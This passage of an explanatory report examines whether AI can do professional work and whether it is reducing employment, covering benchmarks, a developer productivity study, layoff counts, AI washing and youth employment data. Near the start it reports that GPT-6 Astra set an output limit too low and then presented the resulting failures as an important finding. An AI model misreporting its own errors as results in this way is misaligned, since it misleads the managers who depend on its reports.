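Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether AI could do its staff's work. It gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. If a human employee had submitted any of that work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

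Some of the faults were hard to spot. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A manager who read only its report could easily have believed this finding.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's general index of AI capability.

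This is some of the best current evidence for the sceptics, but the list of tasks is biased against AI. Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable one at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If its researchers remove each task that AI masters, the remaining list will always show that AI can't do Epoch's work.

### Right once, or right every time

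An employer also needs to know whether a system that succeeds at one request will later succeed at a slightly different one. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that require the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout.

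They ran every question six times on each of 18 models. Suppose a model is right on five of the six runs. Its ordinary score is 5 ÷ 6, or 83%. But if someone picks four of those runs at random, the chance that all four are right is

C(5,4) ÷ C(6,4) = 5 ÷ 15 = 33%

where C(*n*,4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. Kelly and colleagues multiplied this figure across the four questions in a family to get the chance of sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure.

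If the models' mistakes were random, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 out of 16 answers right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The models did better than that, so their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers came from failures of visual perception. This helps employers, who can learn where a system is weak and send those cases to people.

The test also makes models look less reliable than they would be on a typical set of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had answered wrongly. People who answered one question from each family were right 90.8% of the time, so the best models were probably more accurate than a typical person on a single try. Nobody tested whether the same person would be right sixteen times in a row. If a support desk gets 10,000 enquiries a day, software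 with 97% accuracy will give 300 wrong answers, but this is alarming only if human agents gave fewer wrong answers or less harmful ones.

Some tests of long professional tasks show a similar gap between partial and full success. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers 122 tasks from 55 sub-industries.

| Test | Lenient measure | Strict measure |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's own work, October | 65% of requirements met | No task at the employee standard |
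| Agents' Last Exam, best model | Average score of 77.4% | 45.9% of tasks passed |
| Humanity's First Exam, five best models | 96–98% right on one try | 85.8% right on all sixteen |

Advocates of AI tend to quote the first column, which is more relevant to whether a worker will find the tool useful. Sceptics tend to quote the second, which is more relevant to whether a company can do without that worker.

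### What doubled output did to one company

The effects of AI on a workplace are easiest to see in programming, because software companies record almost everything their programmers do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the product.

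The company reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so staff did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase in pull requests.

AI probably did not cause all of the increase. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and found that it rose by a factor of about 1.5. The rest of the increase occurred across all the developers at once and could have come from better models, automated reviewers or something unrelated to AI. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the researchers treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

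Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The programmers METR studied were working on mature projects, so its finding may still partly hold for old code even if it no longer holds for programming in general.

The extra work went to reviewers. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so there were twice as many per reviewer. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a human reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers did much of the reviewing that people no longer did.

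The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but reversals are a crude measure of quality, because a bug can sit in the code for years before anyone finds it. *Vibe Coding* reports more worrying figures from Faros AI, which collects data on 22,000 developers. By May 2026, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than individual output. The two results may differ because they measure different faults, or because He's company managed the change unusually well.

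*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations working on AI. Pull requests with traces of AI were typically about 8 percentage points less likely than others to get a human review. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people may account for it, rather than people reviewing code less carefully because AI wrote it.

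### More code than software

In a second study of programmers, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of software, which is what customers buy, by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. MIT Sloan reported these findings in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

One possible explanation is that coding is only part of the work. If it takes a share *s* of the time needed for a release, and AI makes it *k* times faster, releases speed up by a factor of

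1 ÷ (1 − s + s ÷ k)

A rise of 180% means *k* = 2.8. If coding takes 36% of the time, the formula gives 1.3, or 30% more releases. Even infinitely fast coding would then add only 56%, unless AI also sped up design, testing, review and talking to customers. (Programmers might also be putting more into each release, or starting projects they never finish.)

The sceptics' point about integration is therefore sound, but it depends on the other steps staying slow. He's company sped up one of those steps, reviewing, by having AI do much of it.

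### What AI companies report about their own work

AI companies have the best models, staff who understand them and strong reasons to use them, so they should be the first to automate their own work. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to a securities filing described in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026). Code contributed per engineer was over 45 times its 2024 level. At Google DeepMind, AI wrote most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026).

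The two figures are compatible because Anthropic counted who wrote the code, while Google DeepMind counted how often a person had to be involved. If an engineer tells Claude what to build, rejects its first attempt and approves the second, Claude wrote the change but the engineer still contributed to it.

The share of pull requests that AI writes can be much larger than the share of labour it saves. By April 2026, the company in He's study labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. If AI had removed 90% of the work, each developer could have produced ten times as many in the same hours. They produced about twice as many, so the human time per pull request fell by roughly half, assuming that working hours barely changed.

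Anthropic's 45-fold increase is a count of code, which may be a poor measure of what engineers achieve, since Google DeepMind saw no significant acceleration in its own AI progress. But its figure of 88% implies that about one code change in eight needed no human steering or contribution, and critics who say AI only ever assists programmers have to explain those changes.

### Why capability does not settle whether jobs go

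As of 2026, the best AI systems match professionals on many tasks, without the hidden human help behind some earlier demonstrations, so the broad claim that AI cannot do professional work no longer holds. The narrower objections are that AI output is uneven, that somebody has to check it, and that speeding up one step creates a backlog at the next. These problems are real and often mean that a firm still needs people, but they are not enough to determine how many.

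Price can matter more than any of them. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can perform three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, though mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with workers on only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at their past rate, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Software is different because running a model that can do a task may cost far less than a person's time.

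Even when software is cheap and capable, its effect on jobs depends on demand, as with the accountants who could each serve twice as many clients. At He's company, pull requests rose by a factor of 3.1 and pull requests per active developer by only 2.09, so the number of people actively writing code must have grown by about

3.1 ÷ 2.09 ≈ 1.5

or roughly half. Some of them were managers who had gone back to programming, so the workforce need not have grown that much.

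## Do companies that blame AI for layoffs replace people with AI?

US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026 and named AI as a reason for 20,992 of them, up from 1,265 in October. These figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new jobs. It began tracking AI as a separate reason in 2023, and its monthly report is the main American count of layoffs blamed on AI. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) notes that the count covers the reasons employers give, not verified causes.

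### How Challenger counts

Challenger, Gray & Christmas assigns a reason to each announced job cut. In July, Visa said it would cut 7% of its jobs as part of a drive for efficiency, and that it expected AI to change how its people worked. The *Challenger Report* (2026) for that month lists those cuts under AI. Visa was describing what it expected AI to do, so the AI total includes jobs that no software had yet taken over.

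CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, warns traders that the count doesn't separate layoffs from jobs that disappear as people leave, or cuts due next month from cuts due years later. The count also misses jobs that a company eliminates in small batches.

The timing problem matters for November's AI total. Procter & Gamble, the maker of Tide and Pampers, said that month that it would employ 20% to 30% fewer people in product supply by 2030, citing AI as one reason. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, lists 15,790 cuts that month in Ohio, where the company is based, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If most of those were Procter & Gamble's and Challenger filed them under AI, a single plan running to 2030 accounts for as much as three-quarters of the month's AI total.

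The rest of the year was just as uneven. The table combines Challenger's reports with monthly figures collected in Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026).

| Period in 2026 | Cuts for which employers named AI | Share of all announced cuts |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 27,645 | 13% |
| April | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 10,970 | 33% |
| August–September | 7,423 | 8% |
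| October | 1,265 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 28% |
| **Year to November** | **142,393** | **21%** |

The series mostly follows the timing of a few large announcements, not changes in the software on sale, which did not get worse between May and October or sixteen times better in November. A single month's figure is therefore a poor guide to how much work AI is taking over.

Total announced cuts fell by 41% compared with the first eleven months of 2025, while cuts blamed on AI rose by 160%. Sceptics often cite this contrast, but the fall is weak evidence against replacement because the federal government's mass dismissals had inflated the 2025 total. Excluding government jobs, announced cuts fell by about 23%.

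Employers blamed AI for about 88,000 more job cuts than in the same months of 2025, and most of the cuts they blame on AI have been in technology. But technology companies' total cuts rose by only about 25,000. If even half of the extra 88,000 were in technology, cuts there for other reasons must have fallen. That could mean companies started blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway, or that AI really became a more important cause as older ones faded, and the totals can't show which.

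### What executives say when nobody is watching

Executives answering a confidential survey have less reason to impress investors. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Three central banks and an Australian university ran the surveys. More than 90% of the executives reported that AI had had no effect on the number of people their firm employed over the previous three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee. (The figure of "over 80%" that still circulates is from the first version of the paper by Yotzov and colleagues.)

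This looks like a flat contradiction of the layoff announcements, but the two sources are closer than they seem. Executives chose from five bands, from a cut of more than 5% to an increase of more than 5%. By giving each band a typical value, Yotzov and colleagues estimated that AI had lowered employment at American firms by 0.09%. Private employers in the United States have about 135 million workers, so this would be

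0.09% × 135 million ≈ 120,000 jobs

over three years. Challenger's AI total for 2023 to 2025 was about 72,000. The bands are wide and the survey average may not reflect the size of each firm, so the calculation is rough, but both figures are tiny in a workforce of that size.

Large companies also make most of the announcements that reach the news, while surveys include many small companies. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, found that larger companies expected AI to reduce their workforces and smaller ones expected it to increase them modestly.

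A later survey suggests that layoffs because of AI are becoming more common, though from a very low level. In August 2026 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked firms in its region what they had done because of AI in the previous six months. Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports that 4% of the service firms using AI had laid off workers because of it, up from 1% a year earlier. The share of service firms using AI rose from 40% to 61% over the same year, so the share of all service firms that had laid people off because of AI rose from 0.4% to 2.4%. No manufacturer reported such layoffs.

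Hiring matters more than layoffs in both surveys. In New York, 15% of the service firms using AI had hired fewer people because of it, and 13% had hired more. The executives in Yotzov's survey expected AI to lower employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years. Some of the British executives were asked how this would happen, and they expected about two-thirds of the reduction to come from hiring fewer people. Challenger can't count jobs that companies never advertised, so its total leaves out what may be the main way AI reduces employment.

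### Four explanations for one announcement

When a company says it is cutting jobs because of AI, at least four different things may be going on. Two questions separate them.

| Explanation | Would the company have cut the jobs if AI did not exist? | Was AI doing the work when the jobs went? |
|---|---|---|
| False attribution | Yes | Usually not |
| Anticipation | No | Not yet |
| Paying for AI | No | No, and it may never do so |
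| Replacement | No | Yes |

Only false attribution is AI washing, in the sense of blaming AI for job cuts made for other reasons.

Paying for AI is the least familiar of the four. Suppose the fictional phone company dismisses its 500 support agents, who cost it $25 million a year, and spends the money on AI that plans its network. Nothing has replaced the agents, so callers wait longer, but the agents would still have their jobs if AI did not exist. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm that keeps the count, thinks this is common in technology. In a statement quoted by CBS News (2026), he argued that whether or not AI is replacing the jobs, it is replacing "the money for those roles".

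A company can do several of these things at once. It might replace 100 agents with software, lay off another 100 because it expects the software to improve, and lay off 50 more whom it wanted to cut anyway. In its public notice, the company would give one reason for all 250 layoffs.

### The case for AI washing

In January 2026, the forecasting firm Oxford Economics made the best-known case that AI washing happens. Its economists suspected that some firms were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story". *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises their reasoning. A company sounds modern if it credits AI for layoffs, but admits to a failure if it blames weak sales or its own excessive hiring.

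They also pointed out that employers had blamed AI for only 4.5% of the job cuts announced in the first eleven months of 2025, when between 1.5 million and 1.8 million American workers were losing their jobs every month. They added that if AI were replacing labour on a large scale, output per worker should have been growing faster, but its growth had slowed.

Both points are good evidence against mass replacement at the time, but not evidence that companies were lying. The 55,000 cuts blamed on AI came to about 0.03% of American employment, so productivity would hardly have changed even if all those companies had told the truth. The first point has also weakened, since the share of announced cuts blamed on AI has risen to 21%. But cuts blamed on AI still average only about 13,000 a month, or less than 1% of monthly job losses by Oxford's figures.

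Forrester, a research firm quoted in Human Resources Director's *AI emerges as most-cited reason for job cuts*, warned that many companies announcing AI layoffs had no mature AI applications ready to do the work. Peter Cappelli, who teaches management at the Wharton School, told Fortune that companies often acknowledge this below the headline of the announcement, where they write that they expect AI to cover the work. He said they "hadn't done it" and are "just hoping."

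A company that cuts jobs because it sincerely hopes AI will do the work is giving its true reason, although Forrester and Cappelli treat such cases as AI washing. Cuts made in anticipation of AI may be much more common than dishonest explanations. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 executives in December 2025 for an article in the Harvard Business Review. They found that 60% of the organisations had already reduced headcount in anticipation of AI, including 21% that had made large cuts. Only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they were actually using.

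The 60% figure is hard to reconcile with the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, conducted at around the same time, in which fewer than one executive in ten reported any effect on employment. Differences in wording may explain part of the gap. An executive who froze hiring because of what AI might do next year could report that to Davenport and Srinivasan, then tell a central bank that AI had had no impact so far. The central bank surveys are the better guide to how common such cuts are, because their panels resemble the whole economy and their staff confirm who is answering. The Harvard survey is more useful for comparing why companies made cuts, and there the gap between 21% and 2% is too wide for wording to explain easily.

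These answers also support the story critique. In the experiment on German tax advisers, an alarming statistic did not change their hiring plans, but the executives in the Harvard survey report having acted on their expectations. Even if those expectations are wrong, the workers have still lost their jobs. A company may hire again if the software works less well than expected, but it may choose different people, pay them less or employ them in another country.

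### Do investors reward companies for blaming AI?

The alleged motive for AI washing is that investors like it. The usual way to check is an event study, which compares a company's share price after an announcement with what the wider market would lead one to expect:

abnormal return = the share's return − the return expected from the market's movement that day

If a share falls 1% on a day when similar shares fall 3%, investors probably liked the news.

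The most widely quoted figure comes from a simple tally rather than an event study. CNBC followed 23 companies that had tied layoffs to AI, and Briefs' *Most S&P 500 Companies That Cut Jobs For AI* (2026) reports that 13 of them were trading below their announcement-day price by 15 May 2026. Nike was down about 35% and the software company Salesforce about 32%. If each share had been as likely to rise as to fall, 13 or more of the 23 would have fallen about a third of the time. The tally also doesn't account for what happened to other companies in the same industries, or for anything else that happened in the meantime.

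Goldman Sachs came closer to a proper test by matching layoff announcements with companies' comments to investors and with later share prices. According to Particle News' *Goldman Sachs finds AI layoff announcements now drive stock declines*, shares fell by about 2% on average after companies presented layoffs as automation or restructuring. So investors do not seem to reward companies in the way the theory assumes.

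Companies may still have a motive to blame AI, however. A company that has decided to cut jobs has to give some reason, and it gains from naming AI if other reasons would hurt it more. Goldman found that shares fell further when companies used the word "restructuring", so automation may be the least damaging explanation, even if it is not good news. Executives may also be slow to notice that investors have changed their minds. Cappelli recalled research on "phantom layoffs", which companies announced but never carried out, and which lifted their share price until investors realised what they were doing.

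Goldman also found that the companies making cuts had weaker profit growth than others in their industries, and faster growth in capital spending, debt and interest costs. The weaker profit growth suggests that companies were wrongly blaming AI for the cuts. Capital spending would be expected to grow faster if they were cutting jobs to pay for AI, but the money could equally be going into warehouses.

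### Amazon: three explanations in eight months

In June 2025 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that he expected AI to shrink the company's corporate workforce over the next few years. In October Amazon announced 14,000 corporate job cuts, calling AI the most transformative technology since the internet and saying that it needed to be leaner. Days later Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least", and attributed them to culture. Amazon announced another 16,000 cuts in January 2026 and attributed them to reducing bureaucracy, as Allwork.Space's *Yale Report* (2026) notes.

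The details don't fit well with the critics' frequent charge of AI washing. Jassy denied that AI was the cause when speaking to investors, the people the AI story is supposed to please. Some of the attribution also came from outsiders. In December 2025, after his denial, a CNBC headline still named Amazon among the companies citing AI for their layoffs. The words "not right now" and the June message both leave open the possibility that Amazon cut jobs in anticipation of AI. Nothing Amazon has published shows that software had taken over the work of the people who left.

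### Commonwealth Bank and Klarna: two kinds of reversal

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice system. The staff's union took the matter to the national employment tribunal. According to the union, the bank had claimed that the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union said calls were rising, managers were offering overtime and team leaders were answering phones. In August the bank apologised, admitted that the jobs were not redundant and let the staff keep them.

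The bank's claim would have been doubtful even if the 2,000 calls were real. If an agent spends 30 hours a week on the phone, 45 agents provide 1,350 hours. For 2,000 calls to take up that much time, each would have to last

1,350 ÷ 2,000 = 0.675 hours

or about 40 minutes. At ten minutes a call, the system would have saved the work of about 11 agents.

The bank had installed a real system and seems to have believed in it, so it cut jobs because it wrongly expected the system to do the work, not as a pretext. The mistake became public because the workers had a union and could take the dispute to a tribunal. An American company that misjudged its software in the same way could dismiss the agents and leave customers on hold.

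Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the most frequently cited reversal, but it only partly reversed course. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost, that quality had suffered, and that it would recruit people again so that customers could always reach a person. Klarna had cut too far, but it kept the assistant, and by November 2025 it estimated that the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents. The case therefore doesn't show that the replacement failed, as many commentators concluded.

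### Salesforce: replacement, in the company's own words

Salesforce has given one of the fullest public accounts of a large company replacing workers with AI. In 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said that AI agents were handling a large share of customer enquiries and that he had cut support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. *The AI Layoff Trap* cites CNBC's report of his reason, "because I need less heads".

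Benioff named the job, the system and the headcount before and after, which few companies do. If the volume of enquiries stayed the same, the remaining staff provided 5,000 ÷ 9,000, or 56%, of the original labour, which is a partial replacement like the one at the fictional phone company.

Salesforce sells the software in question, so Benioff was also advertising it. Headlines about 4,000 layoffs also exaggerated what happened. The company eliminated 4,000 jobs, but it said it had stopped replacing support staff who left and had moved hundreds of others to different departments, so fewer than 4,000 people were laid off.

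### Procter & Gamble: a forecast to 2030

Nobody can yet classify Procter & Gamble's plan. It differs from the others in that the company has given itself years to install the machines, and it need not dismiss anyone. If the workforce shrinks at a steady annual rate *r* over four years, the company reaches the lower and upper ends of its target when

(1 − r)⁴ = 0.8 or (1 − r)⁴ = 0.7

The solutions are about 5% and 9% a year. Many manufacturers lose that share of their staff each year anyway, so leaving some posts empty might be enough. The people who would have been hired then lose out without ever knowing it.

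Even if Procter & Gamble meets its target, AI may explain only part of the result. The company named AI as one reason among others, and factories were replacing workers with machinery long before language models existed. A fair test in 2030 would compare the hours of work per case of detergent at its automated plants and at plants it had not yet converted, and check how much work had gone to outside contractors.

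### Companies that would rather not mention AI

Some companies have good reasons to play down AI's role in layoffs, although critics of AI washing tend to assume that companies exaggerate it. Andy Challenger observes that citing AI can win over investors but put off current and future employees, and he expects companies to become more guarded as regulation develops.

His firm's July report includes the example of Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx that eliminated 12 nursing posts in utilisation review (checking whether treatment is medically necessary) after adopting software from Datavant. The nurses' union said the hospital was replacing people with AI, which hospital leaders called "misleading". The nurses' new contract requires the hospital to meet union leaders if it replaces workers with AI. The hospital therefore had an incentive to call the software something else, and the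 union had an incentive to call it AI.

Challenger filed those 12 posts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)", a category for cuts that employers blame on new technology while only hinting at AI. It counted 20,219 such cuts in 2025. Adding them all to that year's AI total of 54,836 would raise the total by 37%.

New York State requires employers to file a notice before a mass layoff, and since March 2025 the form has included a checkbox for technological innovation or automation as a reason. Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that none of the roughly 160 companies that had filed notices since the change, including Amazon and Goldman Sachs, had ticked the box.

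People who suspect AI washing can cite this result to argue that companies stop blaming AI when they have to fill in an official form, while those who suspect under-reporting can argue that companies are hiding the truth from regulators and unions. But a company that cuts jobs to pay for AI, or because it expects AI to do the work later, can honestly leave the box empty, because no machine has taken over the work yet. The answer would be false only if the company had already replaced people.

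The question is therefore not specific enough to distinguish between the four explanations. It would be better to ask companies when the system went into service, what share of the work it was handling on the day of the notice, and who would do the rest. Commonwealth Bank would have discovered its mistake if it had answered these questions.

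## Has AI reduced employment so far?

Because layoff counts miss the jobs that companies never advertise, researchers have looked for AI's effect in payroll records and government surveys, which cover workers whatever their employers say about AI. These sources record who has a job but not why, so it is hard to tell how much of any change AI caused.

### Why the cause is hard to isolate

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and most researchers compare employment before and after that date. But other conditions affecting the same workers changed at about the same time. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, lists rising interest rates, over-hiring during the pandemic and remote work as other possible causes of job losses. Software companies had hired heavily while borrowing was cheap, and the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022. Remote work also let managers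 consider hiring programmers outside the United States. Programmers would have lost jobs because of these changes even without ChatGPT.

Researchers try to remove such causes by comparing groups. Suppose employment of young programmers falls by 12% while employment of young nurses, whose work is less exposed to AI, grows by 6%. The gap of 18 points leaves out anything that affected both groups equally. It still includes the effect of interest rates if they hurt software companies more than hospitals, so many researchers subtract the same gap among older workers. If older programmers' employment grew by 3% and older nurses' by 5%, the result is

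(−12 − 6) − (3 − 5) = −16 percentage points

The second subtraction helps because high interest rates should also hurt 45-year-old programmers, but it doesn't solve the problem completely. If firms stop hiring for any reason but dismiss nobody, young people do worse, because they need to be hired and most older workers already have jobs. Exposed jobs are also more likely to require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later, and a general hiring freeze can look like an effect of AI.

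### Denmark: effects close to zero

Data on which workers actually use AI provide better evidence. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard used two surveys from late 2023 and 2024, covering 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how pay and hours changed for workers and workplaces that had adopted chatbots and those that had not.

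*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* found almost no labour-market effects from AI chatbots. Its estimates are precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2% after two years, including among heavy users, at workplaces that had invested a lot, and in early-career jobs. The result is therefore not explained by a sample too small to detect an effect. Effects were this small even though most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbot initiatives and workers said they were more productive and had new tasks, as Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) report in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*.

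This is the best evidence against the claim that chatbots were already replacing office workers by 2024. It is less useful for judging the agents that companies can buy in late 2026, which can complete a task rather than help someone with it. The comparison could also miss losses that adopters and non-adopters share. If customers started using free software instead of paying translators, translators who avoided AI would lose work along with those who used it, and the comparison might show no difference between them.

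### The United States: fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The most widely quoted evidence of harm comes from the records of ADP, a large American payroll company. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations, after controlling for other changes at their firms.

In a revision published in August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) switched to a simpler measure. They followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month and divided occupations into fifths, using the exposure scores from *GPTs are GPTs*. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore below where it would have been, had it kept pace,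 by

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

By the new method, the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% less than a year later. The earlier headline figure of 16% used a different method, so it can't be compared with the 19%. Experienced workers show no similar gap.

Young workers in exposed jobs were not leaving or losing them more often. Their rate of departure fell at least as much as it did among young people in other jobs, and the gap came from hiring. (California may be an exception. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, follow unemployment insurance claims there, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite their work as suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates.)

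Employment growth also varied with how people used AI. Anthropic publishes data on whether people ask Claude to do a task outright or to help them with it. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations where requests to do the task outright were more common, by about 10 percentage points for each standard deviation (a measure of how much occupations typically differ). The effect shrank steadily with age. Where requests for help were more common, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced workers. Interest rates do not obviously explain this pattern, but it depends on Claude having sorted the requests correctly.

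### Did the decline start too early?

Iscenko and Millet (2026) object that the timing is wrong. According to Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, they found that job advertisements fell more in occupations exposed to AI, but that the fall began in 2022, before ChatGPT came out. They think rising interest rates fit the dates better. Frank and colleagues (2026) also found that exposed and less exposed jobs were diverging before ChatGPT.

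Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that some of the divergence came first. In their February 2026 reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, they argue that interest rates affect overall employment but poorly explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. Brynjolfsson notes that the work most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, is the least exposed to AI (Fortune, 2026). He and his colleagues also point out that by November 2022 exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position, so the later decline was more than a correction, and that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

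The widening gap helps rule out causes that ended years ago, because people leave this age group after four years. Almost everyone aged 22 to 25 in June 2026 was under 22 or had just turned 22 in November 2022. The effects of a hiring freeze that ended in 2023 would have mostly disappeared from the figures by now. Only a lasting or new cause can explain a gap that was still growing in 2026. AI fits that description, but so does a permanent move of junior work to other countries.

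The revision also tests the rival explanations directly. The table compares young workers' employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, after allowing for each explanation in turn.

| What the researchers allowed for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | ±8 |
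| Working from home | −15.2 points | ±9 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | ±10 |
| All three | −8.0 points | ±11 |

Allowing for interest rates, the explanation critics favour most, barely changes the gap. Allowing for education halves it, and what remains could be due to chance.

Graduates may be having a bad few years for reasons unrelated to AI, which would make the original figure far too high. Or AI may be especially good at what graduates learn from textbooks, in which case allowing for education removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which favours the second explanation. But their sample over-represents large firms and exposed occupations, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary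 of the revision, they add that estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring, the kind that produced the 16% figure, have become more sensitive to how they are calculated.

### A pattern that also followed earlier recessions

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, repeated the comparison with public government employment records from 21 states, subtracting twice as in the example of the programmers and nurses. By the end of 2025, young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16% in relative terms. Applying the same calculation to the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and their aftermath, they found similar falls of about 15% and 18%, which is a reason for caution unrelated to interest rates.

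A relative fall of this size among young workers cannot by itself be a sign of AI, because a similar fall occurred in 2001, before workers had chatbots. In the earlier episodes, however, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs, whereas this time their employment held steady or grew slightly. An ordinary slump in those industries should have hurt both groups.

Meng and Chen also used the national household survey, which showed a relative fall of about 12% by September 2026. When they weighted every combination of occupation, state and month equally, the fall shrank to 2%, which could easily be chance. The decline among young Americans in exposed jobs is probably real, but its size is uncertain, and AI may account for well under half of the 19%.

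### Evidence from firms and freelancers

Studies of individual firms could give better evidence than comparisons of whole occupations, but their findings conflict. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) found that American firms that adopted AI slowed their junior hiring. Meng and Chen cite research linking the use of Copilot, a coding assistant, to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. But a company may both buy Copilot and hire more juniors because it expects to grow.

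Klein Teeselink (2025) compared British firms by how exposed their staff were to AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes what is evidently the same study, which found that highly exposed firms had slowed hiring, particularly for junior posts. This makes an explanation specific to the United States less likely, but interest rates also rose in Britain in 2022, so they remain a possible cause.

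Freelance platforms adjust much faster than firms, because a client who no longer needs a writer simply doesn't post the next job. According to the same report, one study found that four months after ChatGPT's release the number of writing jobs on a platform had fallen by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2%. If the number of writers stayed the same, the average job must also have paid less, by

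1 − (0.948 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 3%

so a count of jobs alone would miss more than half of the loss. Another study found that demand for writing and translation dropped sharply after the release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. Higher interest rates don't explain why clients would suddenly want fewer translators and more programmers.

These losses began with a version of ChatGPT far worse than today's models, which makes the freelance studies hard to reconcile with some critics' claim that AI does not replace anyone. But the studies are a poor guide to the wider economy, because a freelance job is often a single task with a clear end, the kind of weak bundle that Garicano expects AI to take over first.

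### Why the totals look calm

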